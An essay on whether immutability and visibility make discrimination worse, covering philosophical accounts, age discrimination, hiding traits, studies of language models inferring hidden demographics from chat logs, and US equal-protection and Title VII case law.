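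Saying that sex belongs on the list because it is wrong to treat a woman worse for being a woman assumes what needs explaining. The idea that the listed traits are irrelevant to the decisions people make is more promising, but relevance depends on what the decision-maker wants. Thomsen takes an example from the philosopher James Nickel, in which the owners of a large construction company hire only fellow Christians, either because they expect them to work harder or because they want a religious atmosphere. Religion is relevant to those aims, but the policy is still unfair to applicants who aren't Christian.

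Immutability looks better at this point, because whether people can change a trait does not depend on an employer's aims. The counterexamples show that it fits the usual list of protected traits badly, but Thomsen does not consider this decisive, because the list might be mistaken. He says a sound argument for protecting a very different set of traits should not be rejected just because the set is different. That seems right. Thomsen notes that most writing on discrimination before the 1980s was about racism and misogyny, and occasionally religion. Anyone who had judged disability or sexual orientation by its resemblance to those traits might have left it off the list.

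Thomsen also finds it strange to say that an employer who refuses a Black applicant treats her unfairly because she cannot choose not to be Black. He agrees with the legal philosopher Tom Campbell that the issue is "the propriety of the requirement", and that whether the applicant could meet it is secondary. Some requirements are proper even though some people cannot meet them. A school may prefer a teacher without a foreign accent if the pupils will understand her better, and a film director may want a white actor to play Napoleon.

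In the last step, which he calls very serious, Thomsen argues that people's histories with a trait differ too much to produce a single list of protected traits, and that nothing justifies considering only whether people can lose the trait. Responsibility might therefore help explain why a particular decision is unfair to a particular person, but it cannot determine which traits should be protected.

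Thomsen concludes that people can suffer discrimination over any trait, including the number of syllables in their first name. He accepts that racism and misogyny deserve far more attention in practice, because discrimination does more damage the more common it is. But he suggests that laws might do better to specify which treatment they forbid in which settings.

### Can immutability still add weight?

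Thomsen's last step is a stronger objection to the list than to the everyday intuition that immutability strengthens a complaint. Someone with that intuition doesn't need a list and can also consider a person's history. The counterexamples don't refute the intuition either, since it is only that immutability counts when other things are equal.

A better test is to compare two decisions that differ only in whether the person can change the trait. Two of Thomsen's examples come close. Suppose that one employer refuses anyone whose first name has more than two syllables, and another refuses anyone whose birth year has digits that add up to an odd number. Both rules are pointless, and neither group has a history of mistreatment. A Jonathan can become a Jon by filling in a form, but someone born in 1990 can do nothing. (Some people are attached to their names, so the match isn't perfect.)

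The person born in 1990 seems to have a slightly stronger complaint, because Jonathan could get around the rule. But they share most of the complaint. Neither employer should have imposed such a rule, and Jonathan would be right to resent it even if the form were free.

The modest claim needs one amendment, because immutability does not seem to add something in every case. A fire service that rejects an applicant for being too weak has not treated her unfairly, though she is unlucky and perhaps society owes her help in finding other work. If immutability always added something, she would have a complaint against the service that its needs merely outweighed, which is hard to believe. In a passage that Thomsen quotes, Campbell suggests a better view, that unchangeability begins to matter morally only when the requirement is irrelevant or the right at stake is too basic to deny to anyone.

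On this view, immutability multiplies a complaint that already exists. If *p* is how improper the requirement is, and *m* is the extra weight that immutability brings, then:

complaint = *p* × (1 + *m*)

If the requirement is proper, *p* is 0, so the complaint is also 0, even if the trait can't be changed. If *p* is 10 and *m* is 0.2, the complaint is 12 for an unchangeable trait and 10 for one that is easy to change. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured *m*. The comparison of Jonathan with the person born in 1990 suggests that *m* is fairly small when both rules are absurd and only one employer uses them. It could be much larger if most employers used the same rule, because Jonathan could escape all of them at once.

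The reply to Thomsen succeeds in this limited form. But somebody must first decide whether the requirement is proper, and knowing whether a trait is immutable helps little with that decision.

### Age as the hard case

Gosseries points out that age changes throughout life, but that people don't choose where ageing starts, its direction or its speed. If control over a trait were all that mattered, age would deserve as much protection as race, but the law is more lenient about age discrimination. In the United States, the main employment discrimination statute, passed in 1964, does not cover age, and a separate 1967 act protects only people over 40. The European Union's employment directive also gives member states more room to use age than other protected grounds.

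One explanation is that age is a useful proxy. Learning takes time, and bodies develop and then decline, so age predicts some abilities well, especially near the beginning and end of life. It is much less useful for distinguishing a 35-year-old from a 45-year-old. The European Court of Justice has accepted age as a proxy for physical ability in cases about firefighters and pilots, but it rejected a pay scheme that assumed older staff needed more money. Gosseries recognizes that predictive power cannot be the whole explanation, because race will also predict skills in a very racist society that keeps one group out of good schools.

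The political philosopher Juliana Bidadanure gives another explanation in her 2021 book *Justice Across Ages*. In a passage that Lippert-Rasmussen quotes, she writes that age, unlike gender and race, is "not a discrete and immutable feature", because everyone ages and so takes on the burdens and benefits of each age group in turn. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this the comes-to-us-all argument. Suppose a rule costs every worker £1,000 a year from 18 until they turn 25. Everyone who works through those years loses the same £7,000, so none of them ends up behind the others. A rule that cost one ethnic group £1,000 a year over a 45-year career would leave each of its members £45,000 behind.

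Bidadanure still thinks age discrimination can be harmful. She discusses an imaginary city where old people live in miserable, overcrowded homes and young people live in comfort. Everyone gets the same over a lifetime, but she objects because the old and the young are unlikely to live together as equals. In a reply to critics with the same title as the book, Bidadanure (2023) considers two flatmates who can fairly take turns cleaning. If one bullies and exploits the other, though, swapping places every year would not make that acceptable. Passing through every age can even out money and housing, but it does not make up for periods of being treated as an inferior.

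Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that the comes-to-us-all argument has some merit, but argues that it exaggerates the difference between age and race. First, some people die young. A person who faces prejudice against the young and dies at 24 has faced it for her whole adult life. Second, ageing does not bring everyone the same burdens. A middle-aged woman typically loses more by getting a year older than a middle-aged man does, because sexism and ageism combine.

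His third reason is that "age" has several meanings. Chronological age is the time since a person came into existence, biological age depends on health and fitness, and what he calls behavioural age depends on how old a person's behaviour makes them seem. An employer might hire a fitness trainer who is chronologically 50 but biologically 30 according to a medical test, and turn down another who is chronologically 30 but biologically 50. Everyone's chronological age rises every year, but some people live long lives without ever seeming old. Discrimination based on biological or behavioural age therefore affects some people and not others, much as racial discrimination does.

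Another problem is that an old worker will not grow out of a rule against the old, as a young worker can expect to do with a rule against the young. The argument can justify the rule to him only on the ground that he was favoured earlier, which may be false. If employers favoured seniority when he was 25 and favour youth now that he is 60, he has been disadvantaged at both ages. Dewhurst (2023) goes further and finds no compelling reason to treat age as an exception among the grounds of discrimination.

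Some age rules, then, are easier to accept because the disadvantage is temporary and widely shared, even though people can't control their age. People can leave a disadvantaged group by ageing as well as by choice, which suggests that the extra weight *m* should be small for a minimum working age and larger for a rule against workers over 60. The American act that protects only people over 40 roughly fits this pattern.

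Lippert-Rasmussen also considers the objection that discrimination based on biological age is perhaps less serious than racial discrimination, because people can influence their biological age by living healthily. He grants that they have some influence but warns against exaggerating it, since no 58-year-old can choose to have the body of a 38-year-old. He also doubts that control over a trait matters on every theory of what makes discrimination wrong.

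### Where other theories locate the wrong

To explain that doubt, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a pill that lets people change their sexual orientation. Suppose an employer refuses to hire gay applicants both before and after the pill becomes available, and nothing else changes, including the employer's attitude and how society treats gay people. The two cases then differ only in whether applicants can change their orientation.

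The example is complicated by the fact that many people would see taking the pill as a serious loss. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that control may make little difference when a trait is part of how someone sees herself. It would therefore help to compare two applicants, one who would hate to take the pill and one who wouldn't mind.

Benjamin Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong when it shows disrespect, which he understands as a failure in how someone deliberates. According to the encyclopedia, respecting people as equals means finding out what their interests are and weighing them properly. The employer discounts gay applicants' interests both before and after the pill, so the basic wrong is the same. Changeability could matter indirectly, because an applicant who cannot escape the rule has more at stake, and ignoring a larger interest may be a worse failure.

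Eidelson also thinks that people deserve respect as individuals. Foran describes Eidelson's example of a Black lawyer whose CV mentions a wine-tasting club and no sports. His mentor tells him about the firm's basketball team but not its wine club. She has given more weight to his race, which he did not choose, than to evidence of an interest he chose. But a stereotype about a religion he had joined could have misled her in the same way, so the wrong does not depend on the trait being unchosen.

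Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when its social meaning is demeaning, which depends on history, the setting and whether the person discriminating has power over the other. Sorting pupils by race for a school assembly would demean them, while sorting them by surname would not. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that a pill that could change sexual orientation would not make homophobic discrimination any less demeaning, which seems right. An employer who told applicants to take it would probably add an insult. Immutability hardly matters on Hellman's account, except where people use the supposed fixity of a trait to express contempt.

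Critics question whether social meaning matters by itself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a tourist who uses a slur without knowing what it means. If the word harms nobody and the tourist is not at fault for her ignorance, it is hard to say what she did wrong. If it does harm someone, that harm may explain why using the word was wrong better than its social meaning does.

Foran asks a more legal question about what a trait needs before the law should protect it. He says the trait must be generally morally irrelevant and socially salient, which for him means that many people treat those who have it as less than equals. Sexual orientation meets both conditions, with or without the pill. Hair colour is morally irrelevant and, as Foran treats it, unchangeable, but too few people look down on others for it. Being a murderer can't be undone and attracts hostility, but it is morally relevant.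 Supporting a football team is a choice and usually of no social importance, though Foran makes an exception for places like Glasgow, where it can attract real hostility.

For Foran, protected grounds are often immutable but need not be. Responsibility may still play a part in his first condition, because it is hard to explain why a murderer's record is morally relevant and his race is not without mentioning that he did something. That explanation depends on how he came to have the record, not on whether he can now lose it.

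### Harm, and the case of algorithms

Changeability matters more if discrimination is wrong because of its effects. Lippert-Rasmussen's book *Born Free and Equal* defends the view that discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been in a suitable alternative situation, with harms to people who are already badly off given more weight. Before the pill is available, both gay applicants lose the job. Afterwards, the one who doesn't mind taking it can get hired, so the rule harms him less. The other still loses either the job or something he values more. On this view, immutability is one cause of harm among others, and how much it matters depends on what people would have to give up to avoid the harm.

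Slavny and Parr (2015), in *Harmless Discrimination*, object that discrimination can be wrong without harming anyone. They imagine Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who rejects applicants with dark skin because she dislikes their company. She uses her connections to get each of them an extra place at Oxford, which they would like just as much. She also hides her actions, so they do not encourage racism elsewhere. One could reply that the applicants are still harmed in one respect, because they lose the Cambridge place. Slavny and Parr therefore add a case without any loss, in which an employee votes against a job candidate because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

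These acts seem wrong, and they would seem just as wrong if Helen and the voter objected to a religion that the applicants could leave. A harm account can explain why immutability often makes discrimination worse, but it probably leaves out a part of the wrong that is the same whether or not the trait can be changed.

Mental states are harder to find when software makes the decision, so Thomsen expects theories based on the discriminator's state of mind to fit such systems poorly. He explains algorithmic indirect discrimination by harm instead. He first argues against the common idea that a system is fair when some statistic, such as accuracy, is equal across groups. Suppose a program diagnoses cancer correctly for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients. With 1,000 patients in each group, it makes 10 mistakes in the majority group and 50 in the minority group. If nobody can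 improve it for the minority, the only way to equalise accuracy is to misdiagnose 40 more majority patients. That would help no one, and Thomsen sees no reason to do it.

Thomsen judges a classification by whom it hurts and how badly. Any wrong diagnosis is bad for a patient, but a prisoner seeking parole benefits from a mistake that makes him look safe. University admissions are a harder case because, if there are 100 places, retraining the program that selects students changes who misses out but not how many do. Thomsen argues that the total harm can still differ, because some people are more vulnerable than others. A rejection does more damage to someone who is already poor, and unequal treatment can spread stigma and mistrust through a whole group.

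On this account, two rejected applicants who suffer equal harm have equal complaints, even if only one of them could have changed the feature that counted against her. But being unable to change it plausibly makes a person more vulnerable, because she will get the same answer every time she applies. In Thomsen's account, what a diagnostic program's developers can change matters more directly. If they could make the program more accurate for minority patients without making others worse off, its extra mistakes harm those patients. He argues that the difference in accuracy does not harm them in this way if no better program is possible, although the wrong diagnoses are still bad for them.

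### Freedom from having to think about a trait

Choice has a more explicit role in Sophia Moreau's theory. She argues that discrimination fails to treat people as equals, and that it can do so by keeping a group in an inferior position, denying someone goods she needs to take part in society as an equal, or restricting her "deliberative freedom". This is the freedom to decide where to live and work, whom to spend time with and how to appear in public without always having to count some trait as a drawback.

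A gay man who has to consider employers' hostility before every job application lacks this freedom. The pill restores it only if he can take it without regret. Otherwise, he has one more thing to consider each time he applies. He might even feel freer if change were impossible, because nobody could ask why he hadn't tried to change.

According to the encyclopedia, Moreau thinks that a loss of deliberative freedom is more likely to violate a person's rights when it reflects other people's assumptions about her than when it reflects her own choices. She also thinks that people have no right to a deliberative freedom that would set back other people's interests too far. A smoker who has to plan her day around smoking bans has a weaker claim than a woman who has to plan hers around employers' assumptions about motherhood, because the smoker took up the habit herself and her smoke affects others.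 The main question is still where the burden comes from, so a convert who could leave her religion may have as strong a claim as someone born into it.

Critics doubt that denying people deliberative freedom is a wrong separate from subordination. Whether a trait is always on someone's mind seems to depend on how many people penalise it, and so on whether society keeps the whole group in an inferior position. If the critics are right, choice matters much less than it does in Moreau's account, because a society can subordinate a religious minority as thoroughly as an ethnic one.

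## Does it matter whether a trait can be seen or hidden?

A gay man who expects hostility from an employer can avoid mentioning his orientation at the interview, but a Black applicant usually cannot hide her race. Because of this difference, many people think visible traits deserve more protection. American courts have partly agreed, asking among other things whether a group has an "obvious" or "distinguishing" characteristic.

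### Why visibility seems to make discrimination worse

Yoshino, in *Assimilationist Bias in Equal Protection*, sets out the case that visibility matters before rejecting it. People with a visible trait have little control over who knows about it, while people with a hidden trait can often choose whom to tell. A visible trait can therefore affect how landlords, shop assistants and passers-by treat someone. One study Yoshino cites found that children with congenital heart disease were better adjusted than children with facial burn scars, although the heart disease was much more dangerous. The two conditions also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence about visibility.

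Prejudice against a visible trait is also easier to act on. A landlord who wants to avoid tenants with criminal records has to pay for a check, but one who wants to avoid Black tenants only has to look at the applicant. The philosopher Hans Jonas observed that sight works instantly, works from a distance, and seems objective. This encourages hasty judgements, because an observer can form an opinion of someone without speaking to her. If he then turns her away, he never learns that he was wrong. An accent can invite the same hasty judgement.

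Racism and sexism are invisible even though race and sex are visible. The legal scholar Barbara Flagg imagined a hiring committee that questions every candidate closely about their competence. A Black candidate might reasonably wonder whether the questions come from a stereotype about Black people's intelligence, even if the stereotype played no part. Yoshino points out that having to wonder can itself be a disadvantage.

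Some punishments work by making a hidden trait visible. One American court made a drunk driver put a bumper sticker about his conviction on his car, and another made a sex offender put warning signs on his home. These punishments would have little point if it made no difference whether strangers knew.

### Converting, passing and covering

Yoshino objects that if the law protects only people who cannot change or hide a trait, it puts pressure on everyone else to change or hide theirs. He calls changing the trait converting, as when gay people undergo psychotherapy that is supposed to make them heterosexual. Passing means keeping the trait but hiding it. Under the "don't ask, don't tell" policy that Congress enacted in 1993, for example, gay people could serve in the US military as long as they kept their orientation secret. Covering means letting others know about the trait but playing it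 down. An employer demands covering if it keeps openly gay staff but dismisses a lesbian for holding a public commitment ceremony with her partner.

A Nigerian applicant for a job in London could face the same demands about her speech. She might be expected to lose her accent for good, put on a local one at work, or keep her own but avoid Nigerian expressions.

People with visible traits also face this pressure. Yoshino (2002) argues in *Covering* that women and racial minorities generally cannot convert or pass but routinely face demands to cover. His earlier article gives an example from the Black legal scholar Patricia Williams. A colleague told her that she made too much of her race and that he didn't even think of her as Black. He later said he wished the school could find more Black people like her.

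Yoshino adds that antisemitic laws are no more legitimate than racist ones, even though Jews can generally change or conceal their religion. The state should change an unjust law instead of expecting people to avoid its effects. He accepts that some pressure to assimilate is proper, such as requiring children to learn to read. So for him, as for Campbell, the main question is whether the demand is proper.

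This is a convincing reply to anyone who would deny people protection because they can hide a trait. It is weaker against the more modest claim that being unable to hide a trait makes discrimination harder to bear.

### Are hidden groups politically weaker?

Another defence of favouring visible groups is that people who can blend in are better able to protect their interests in politics. In a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" might call for closer judicial scrutiny. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, takes "discrete" to mean that outsiders can easily identify a group's members, and "insular" to mean that the members interact often with one another. He argues that once everyone can vote and organise, both properties are usually political advantages.

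His argument about hidden groups draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that people complain less about a bad situation when they can easily leave it. A Black person cannot escape other people's views of Black people, so protest is one of the few options left, whereas a gay person can avoid much of the hostility by keeping their sexuality private. Unlike organisers of a Black civil rights group, organisers of a gay rights group therefore have to persuade each member to come out, at some personal sacrifice, before the group can do much in public.

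Scattered groups have a different difficulty, which is organising. Ackerman imagines two groups that each make up 12% of the population. Members of one share churches, businesses and unions, while members of the other rarely meet. Everyone in either group would benefit from a good lobby, but each person is tempted to let others pay for it. In the close-knit group, neighbours notice who hasn't contributed, news spreads easily, and members already have leaders they trust. If they also live near one another, their votes might decide the result in 20 to 30 congressional districts.

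Yoshino describes coming out as a prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each act cautiously all end up worse off. If two gay colleagues both come out, they can support each other. If only one does, she bears the burden alone while the other shares any benefits. Neither can safely ask what the other plans to do, because asking would reveal that she is gay. Both may therefore stay hidden, even though they would prefer to be open together. The problem is milder when people can confide in one trusted person first.

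Prejudice can cancel the advantages of being visible and close-knit. In Ackerman's example, a legislator is 20 votes short of passing a bill but will not approach a bloc of 25 minority members, because his own voters would never forgive him. Ackerman thinks prejudice would have to be intense and widespread to have this effect.

People with hidden traits can also enter institutions that would have turned them away. In 1986, Justice Lewis Powell cast the deciding vote to uphold a law against sodomy. One of his clerks, who was gay, considered telling him but decided not to. Some commentators think Powell might have voted differently if he had known, though Yoshino doubts that we can assume this. The clerk had reached a position of influence without disclosing his orientation, but he would have had to disclose it to make full use of that position.

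Yoshino concludes that visibility strengthens some groups and weakens others, depending on the circumstances. That seems right, and is a good reason for courts not to use visibility as a test of political weakness. But Ackerman's argument is about groups' influence on legislation. A group may be badly organised even though most of its members avoid daily insults by staying hidden, so we can infer little from his argument about how much a particular act of discrimination hurts someone.

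### The costs of hiding

The sociologist Erving Goffman, on whom Yoshino relies, described how much work hiding a trait can take. A person with a stammer may rearrange sentences to avoid certain words. Hiding can also be lonely. An unmarried woman who pretends to have a husband has to listen to her married friends disparage single women, while other single women don't know she is one of them. And if people find out, they may think her dishonest as well as different. In 1968, the Supreme Court observed that many Americans who could keep their alcoholism secret did so, and avoided treatment as a result.

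The earlier sum compared the loss from a classification with the cost of changing the trait, and hiding adds another option. If hiding costs *H*, the chance of discovery is *q*, and discovery brings a loss *D*, then on average:

burden of hiding = *H* + *q* × *D*

Suppose that being open about a trait places a burden of 10 on someone, hiding it places a burden of 3, and being discovered adds 12 because she also looks dishonest. If the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding carries an average burden of 5.4, while someone whose trait is visible and unchangeable bears the full 10. If the chance of discovery is 70%, the average burden of hiding rises to 11.4, and a person who could hide the trait would do better to be open from the start. The break-even point is about 58%. These numbers are only illustrative, and for a person who would have to hide a partner or a faith, the burden of hiding could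 exceed 10 even without discovery.

Being able to hide a trait can also be a disadvantage, because others may insist that people hide it. The US military could order gay soldiers to stay silent about their orientation, but an order to hide their race would have been futile.

### When software infers a hidden trait

Goffman noted that a trait's visibility depends on the observer, since a doctor may see signs of syphilis that a passer-by would not. Software can now detect signs that an untrained person would miss in material people produce all the time, including messages, searches, recordings and photographs.

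Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested this in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, using the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to remove messages in which users stated their own age, gender, religion or background. They then asked the same model to infer each user's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

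An F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 when every answer is right. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed no more than the first 5% of the history. But its accuracy varied a lot between groups.

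| Group | Number of users | Share the model identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |
| Living in India | 456 | 95% |
| Living in Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Living in Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Living in Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model's written explanations suggest why. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was male or Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and contemporary interests as a sign of being young. In one set of predictions, it named a country outside the study 124 times, and 113 of those answers were the United States or the United Kingdom.

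Some successes were easy because the filter removed only users' statements about themselves. Portuguese, for example, was a strong clue that someone lived in Brazil. The volunteers were also younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. A newer model might do better or refuse the task.

Zaman and Garimella also tested how well the model could infer more sensitive traits for 212 of the Indian volunteers. For religion, it scored 0.71 from ChatGPT histories and 0.83 from YouTube searches. About four in five Indians are Hindu, so if the sample was similar, a program that always answered "Hindu" would also score about 0.71. For voting preference, the best score was only 0.52.

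Politics was easier to infer in a study of Americans, where there were only two possible answers. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o posts on non-political topics and asked whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat. From a single text, the model scored only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. When the researchers combined its most confident answers, it scored 0.69 for Debate.org users and 0.80 for Reddit users. Posts about religion and economics were more revealing than posts about sport or music. The Reddit result probably overstates how well the model would do with ordinary voters, because the researchers chose people whose comments were popular in openly partisan forums.

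Recordings and images can also reveal traits. In *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), open-source models identified speakers' gender from audio with an average accuracy of 92.89%, but did worse than random guessing when they had only transcripts. Human listeners can usually hear a speaker's gender too, so this result doesn't show that models can detect a hidden trait, though the benchmark also covers health, income and education. Some traits remain difficult to infer. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models on invented social media profiles, and the best model scored 78 for occupation, while no model reached 6 for income.

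### Right and wrong inferences

A correct inference takes away a person's control over who knows about a trait. In the sum above, it raises *q*, so hiding may stop being worthwhile even though no human observer has become more perceptive. It also leaves people with much the same uncertainty as Flagg's job candidate. An applicant who has kept her religion private may never learn whether a program inferred it, or whether the inference affected the result.

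A wrong inference can do as much damage as a correct one. If a program labels a straight man gay and a homophobic employer believes it, the man loses the job just as a gay man would. He cannot protect himself by converting or passing, because he has no such trait to change or hide. He could stop doing whatever led to the label, but only if he knew what it was. Some mistakes help people, as when a program mistakes a woman for a man and spares her a sexist employer's prejudice. She still has no control over the outcome, and the same mistake could keep her from seeing a job advertisement aimed at women engineers. Zaman and Garimella call attention to both kinds of harm, but they measured only the inferences, not what advertisers or employers do with them.

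Models may infer some traits from very little information. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) compared active accounts with suspended ones that showed only a picture and a screen name. The models guessed gender and political orientation with about the same accuracy for both groups of accounts, so they may have been judging politics by appearance or name alone. Such superficial judgements made visible traits seem to need special protection, but political orientation is a hidden trait.

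The visibility of a trait does not seem to matter in itself. An employer might reject two Catholics for the same job because of their religion, having seen one wear a crucifix to the interview and used software to infer the other's faith from her search history. Being visibly Catholic does not give the first applicant a stronger complaint. If anything, the second has an extra complaint, because she had chosen to keep her religion private. Eye colour is also visible to everyone, but employers rarely reject anyone because of it.

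Visibility therefore seems to matter only because it exposes people to prejudice in a way they cannot control. It still makes a practical difference, since a stranger on the street can see a person's race but not her search history. But an employer with the right software may know as much about a hidden trait as about a visible one, or may wrongly believe it does.

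## How have courts used immutability to decide who is protected?

Judges have had to decide how much immutability matters without first settling the philosophical questions about it. In the United States, the issue usually arises under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Almost every law treats some people differently from others, so courts first decide how closely to examine the difference. The Congressional Research Service describes three levels of scrutiny in *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* (2026).

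| Level | What the government must show | Classifications that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | A reasonable relation to a legitimate purpose | Most, including income and disability |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial relation to an important objective | Sex |
| Strict scrutiny | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest | Race, colour, national origin |

Lawyers call a group suspect if laws that single it out get strict scrutiny, and quasi-suspect if they get intermediate scrutiny. Immutability is one factor courts consider when deciding whether a group has either status. Others include a history of discrimination and a lack of political power.

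### Birth outside marriage, and sex

Henry Clyde Stokes died in 1967 of injuries from his job in Louisiana. He had been living with Willie Mae Weber, their child and his four children by his wife, who was in a mental hospital. Weber gave birth to a second child by him after his death. State law gave children like Weber's a lower-priority claim to compensation than the other four, and the money ran out before her two received any.

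In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled for Weber's children by eight votes to one. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that "no child is responsible for his birth", which concerns how the children acquired their status. But he also considered whether anyone could have changed it. Louisiana did not let a man legally acknowledge children whose mother he had not been free to marry, so Stokes could not have changed their status. A year earlier, the Court had upheld a Louisiana inheritance rule against another child born outside marriage, partly because her father could have made a will or married her mother. She was as blameless as Weber's children, so she should have won too if blamelessness had been enough.

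The next year, the Court decided a sex discrimination case. Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, wanted a housing allowance and medical benefits for her husband. A male officer got these for his wife automatically, but a female officer had to prove that her husband depended on her for more than half of his support. Joseph Frontiero did not qualify because his veterans' benefits of $205 a month covered more than half of his living expenses, which were about $354.

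Eight justices sided with the couple in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), but only four treated sex as "inherently suspect", like race. Writing for those four, Justice William Brennan called sex "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth". Helfand reads "determined solely by the accident of birth" as the definition of "immutable", so that an immutable trait is an accident of birth, whether or not a person can change it.

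Brennan saw that immutability alone did not set sex apart, because people do not choose their intelligence or most physical disabilities either. He added that sex, unlike those traits, often has no bearing on a person's ability to contribute to society. Lawyers quote this opinion more than any other on immutability, yet in it immutability counts only when the trait is also irrelevant, much as the philosopher Tom Campbell suggested it should. Brennan never got a fifth vote for strict scrutiny, and since 1976 the Court has applied intermediate scrutiny to classifications based on sex.

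### Winning without a protected status

In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), the Court struck down, by five votes to four, a Texas law that withheld school funding for children who were in the country illegally and let districts refuse to enrol them. Brennan wrote for the majority that people without legal status were not a suspect class, because entering the country illegally is usually a voluntary act and the resulting status is not "absolutely immutable". But their children could control neither their parents' conduct nor their own status, so the majority required Texas to give a substantial reason for leaving them uneducated, and found none of its reasons good enough.

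People with intellectual disabilities won a similarly limited victory in *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985). The Texas city of Cleburne had refused a permit for a group home for 13 people, although fraternity houses and nursing homes did not need one. The justices accepted that the residents' disabilities were immutable but declined to treat people with intellectual disabilities as a quasi-suspect class. They worried that they would then have to do the same for the aging, the mentally ill and the infirm. They also thought that legislators were already trying to help people with intellectual disabilities. The residents still won, because the city's refusal seemed to rest on irrational prejudice.

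In a footnote, the Court quoted the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who saw no reason to think that politicians lack sympathy for people with conditions they can't help. This is a serious objection to using immutability as a sign that the political process has failed. If most voters think it is unfair to penalise people for what they cannot change, people with immutable traits may need less help from judges, unless prejudice overrides that sympathy.

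The Court had already declined to treat older people as a suspect class in a 1976 case about a Massachusetts rule that made state police officers retire at 50. It found that older people had not suffered a comparable history of unequal treatment. Judges have mostly used the present multi-factor test to turn groups away. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) that, as far as she could tell, the Court had never recognised a new suspect class under that test.

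### Traits people should not have to change

When the US Army drafted Perry Watkins in 1967, he told it that he was gay. The Army repeatedly re-enlisted him, then tried to remove him in the 1980s under a stricter policy. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1989 on the narrow ground that the Army had known all along. Judge William Norris agreed with the result but would have held that the policy denied Watkins equal protection.

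To reach that conclusion, Norris had to answer the argument that people can change their sexual orientation. He replied that the Supreme Court had never required a protected trait to be strictly immutable. Foreigners can become citizens, for example, and people can have operations to change their sex. He argued that racial discrimination would not become constitutional if doctors found a cheap and painless way to change skin colour. In his view, a trait was immutable if it was so central to a person's identity that it would be "abhorrent" for the government to penalise someone for keeping it, however easy it was to change physically.

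Norris's view influenced later litigation over same-sex marriage. Clarke lists many federal courts that adopted some version of it, along with the highest courts of California, Connecticut, Iowa and New Mexico. One federal judge in Wisconsin held in 2014 that it was enough for sexual orientation to be fundamental to a person's identity, whether or not it was immutable. Under that approach, courts could drop the word "immutable" without changing any result.

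In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that states must license and recognise same-sex marriages. James Obergefell had married John Arthur in Maryland, but their home state of Ohio would not name Obergefell as the surviving spouse on Arthur's death certificate.

Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion described sexual orientation as "immutable", but as Clarke points out, he did not say what he meant by the word or what part it played in the decision. He cited a brief in which the American Psychological Association and other groups made more careful claims. They argued that most gay men and lesbians do not experience their orientation as a voluntary choice, that attempts to change it are unlikely to work, and that it determines with whom a person is likely to find a fulfilling relationship. The first two claims support something close to strict immutability,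 and the third supports the extended kind. Kennedy did not need to choose between them, because he based the decision mainly on the right to marry, read together with equal protection, and never declared gay people a suspect class.

### Which traits belong to a race?

In employment law, some judges use immutability to decide which characteristics count as part of a protected ground. Judges do not need it to decide which groups are covered, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

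In an early case, decided in 1975, a federal appeals court ruled against a man whom a Georgia newspaper had refused to hire because of his long hair, although it employed women with long hair. The judges reasoned that Title VII protects equal opportunity by barring discrimination based on immutable characteristics, and that a rule about hair length has more to do with how an employer runs its business than with equal opportunity.

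Courts used the same reasoning to reject the claim of Chastity Jones, a Black woman who in 2010 received a job offer from Catastrophe Management Solutions, an insurance claims company in Alabama. A manager told her that the company did not allow dreadlocks because they "tend to get messy", and withdrew the offer when Jones would not cut hers off. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, sued on her behalf. It argued that dreadlocks suit the texture of many Black people's hair and are culturally associated with Black people, so banning dreadlocks is racial discrimination.

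In *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a discrimination lawsuit over a hairstyle. The judges accepted that an employer may not reject someone for having the natural hair texture of Black people, which is immutable. But they treated a hairstyle as a choice, even when it is closely associated with a race. They relied partly on a 1980 decision about a bilingual worker who was fired for speaking Spanish. They acknowledged that the line between mutable and immutable characteristics of race can be a fine one.

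The distinction between mutable and immutable traits is odd in Title VII, which also covers religion. The statute defines religion to include religious practices, which employers must accommodate unless doing so would cause undue hardship. A Rastafarian who wore dreadlocks as part of her faith would therefore have had a better claim than Jones, even if she had joined the faith as an adult.

State legislatures have changed the result without deciding whether hairstyles are immutable. In 2019, California passed the first statewide CROWN Act, which defines race to include traits historically associated with it, such as hair texture and "protective hairstyles" like braids, locks and twists. More than two dozen states have passed similar laws. Courts still have to decide what these laws cover. In 2024, a Texas judge ruled that a school could punish Darryl George, a Black student, for the length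 of his locks, because the state's act protected the style but did not mention length.

### Transgender status since 2025

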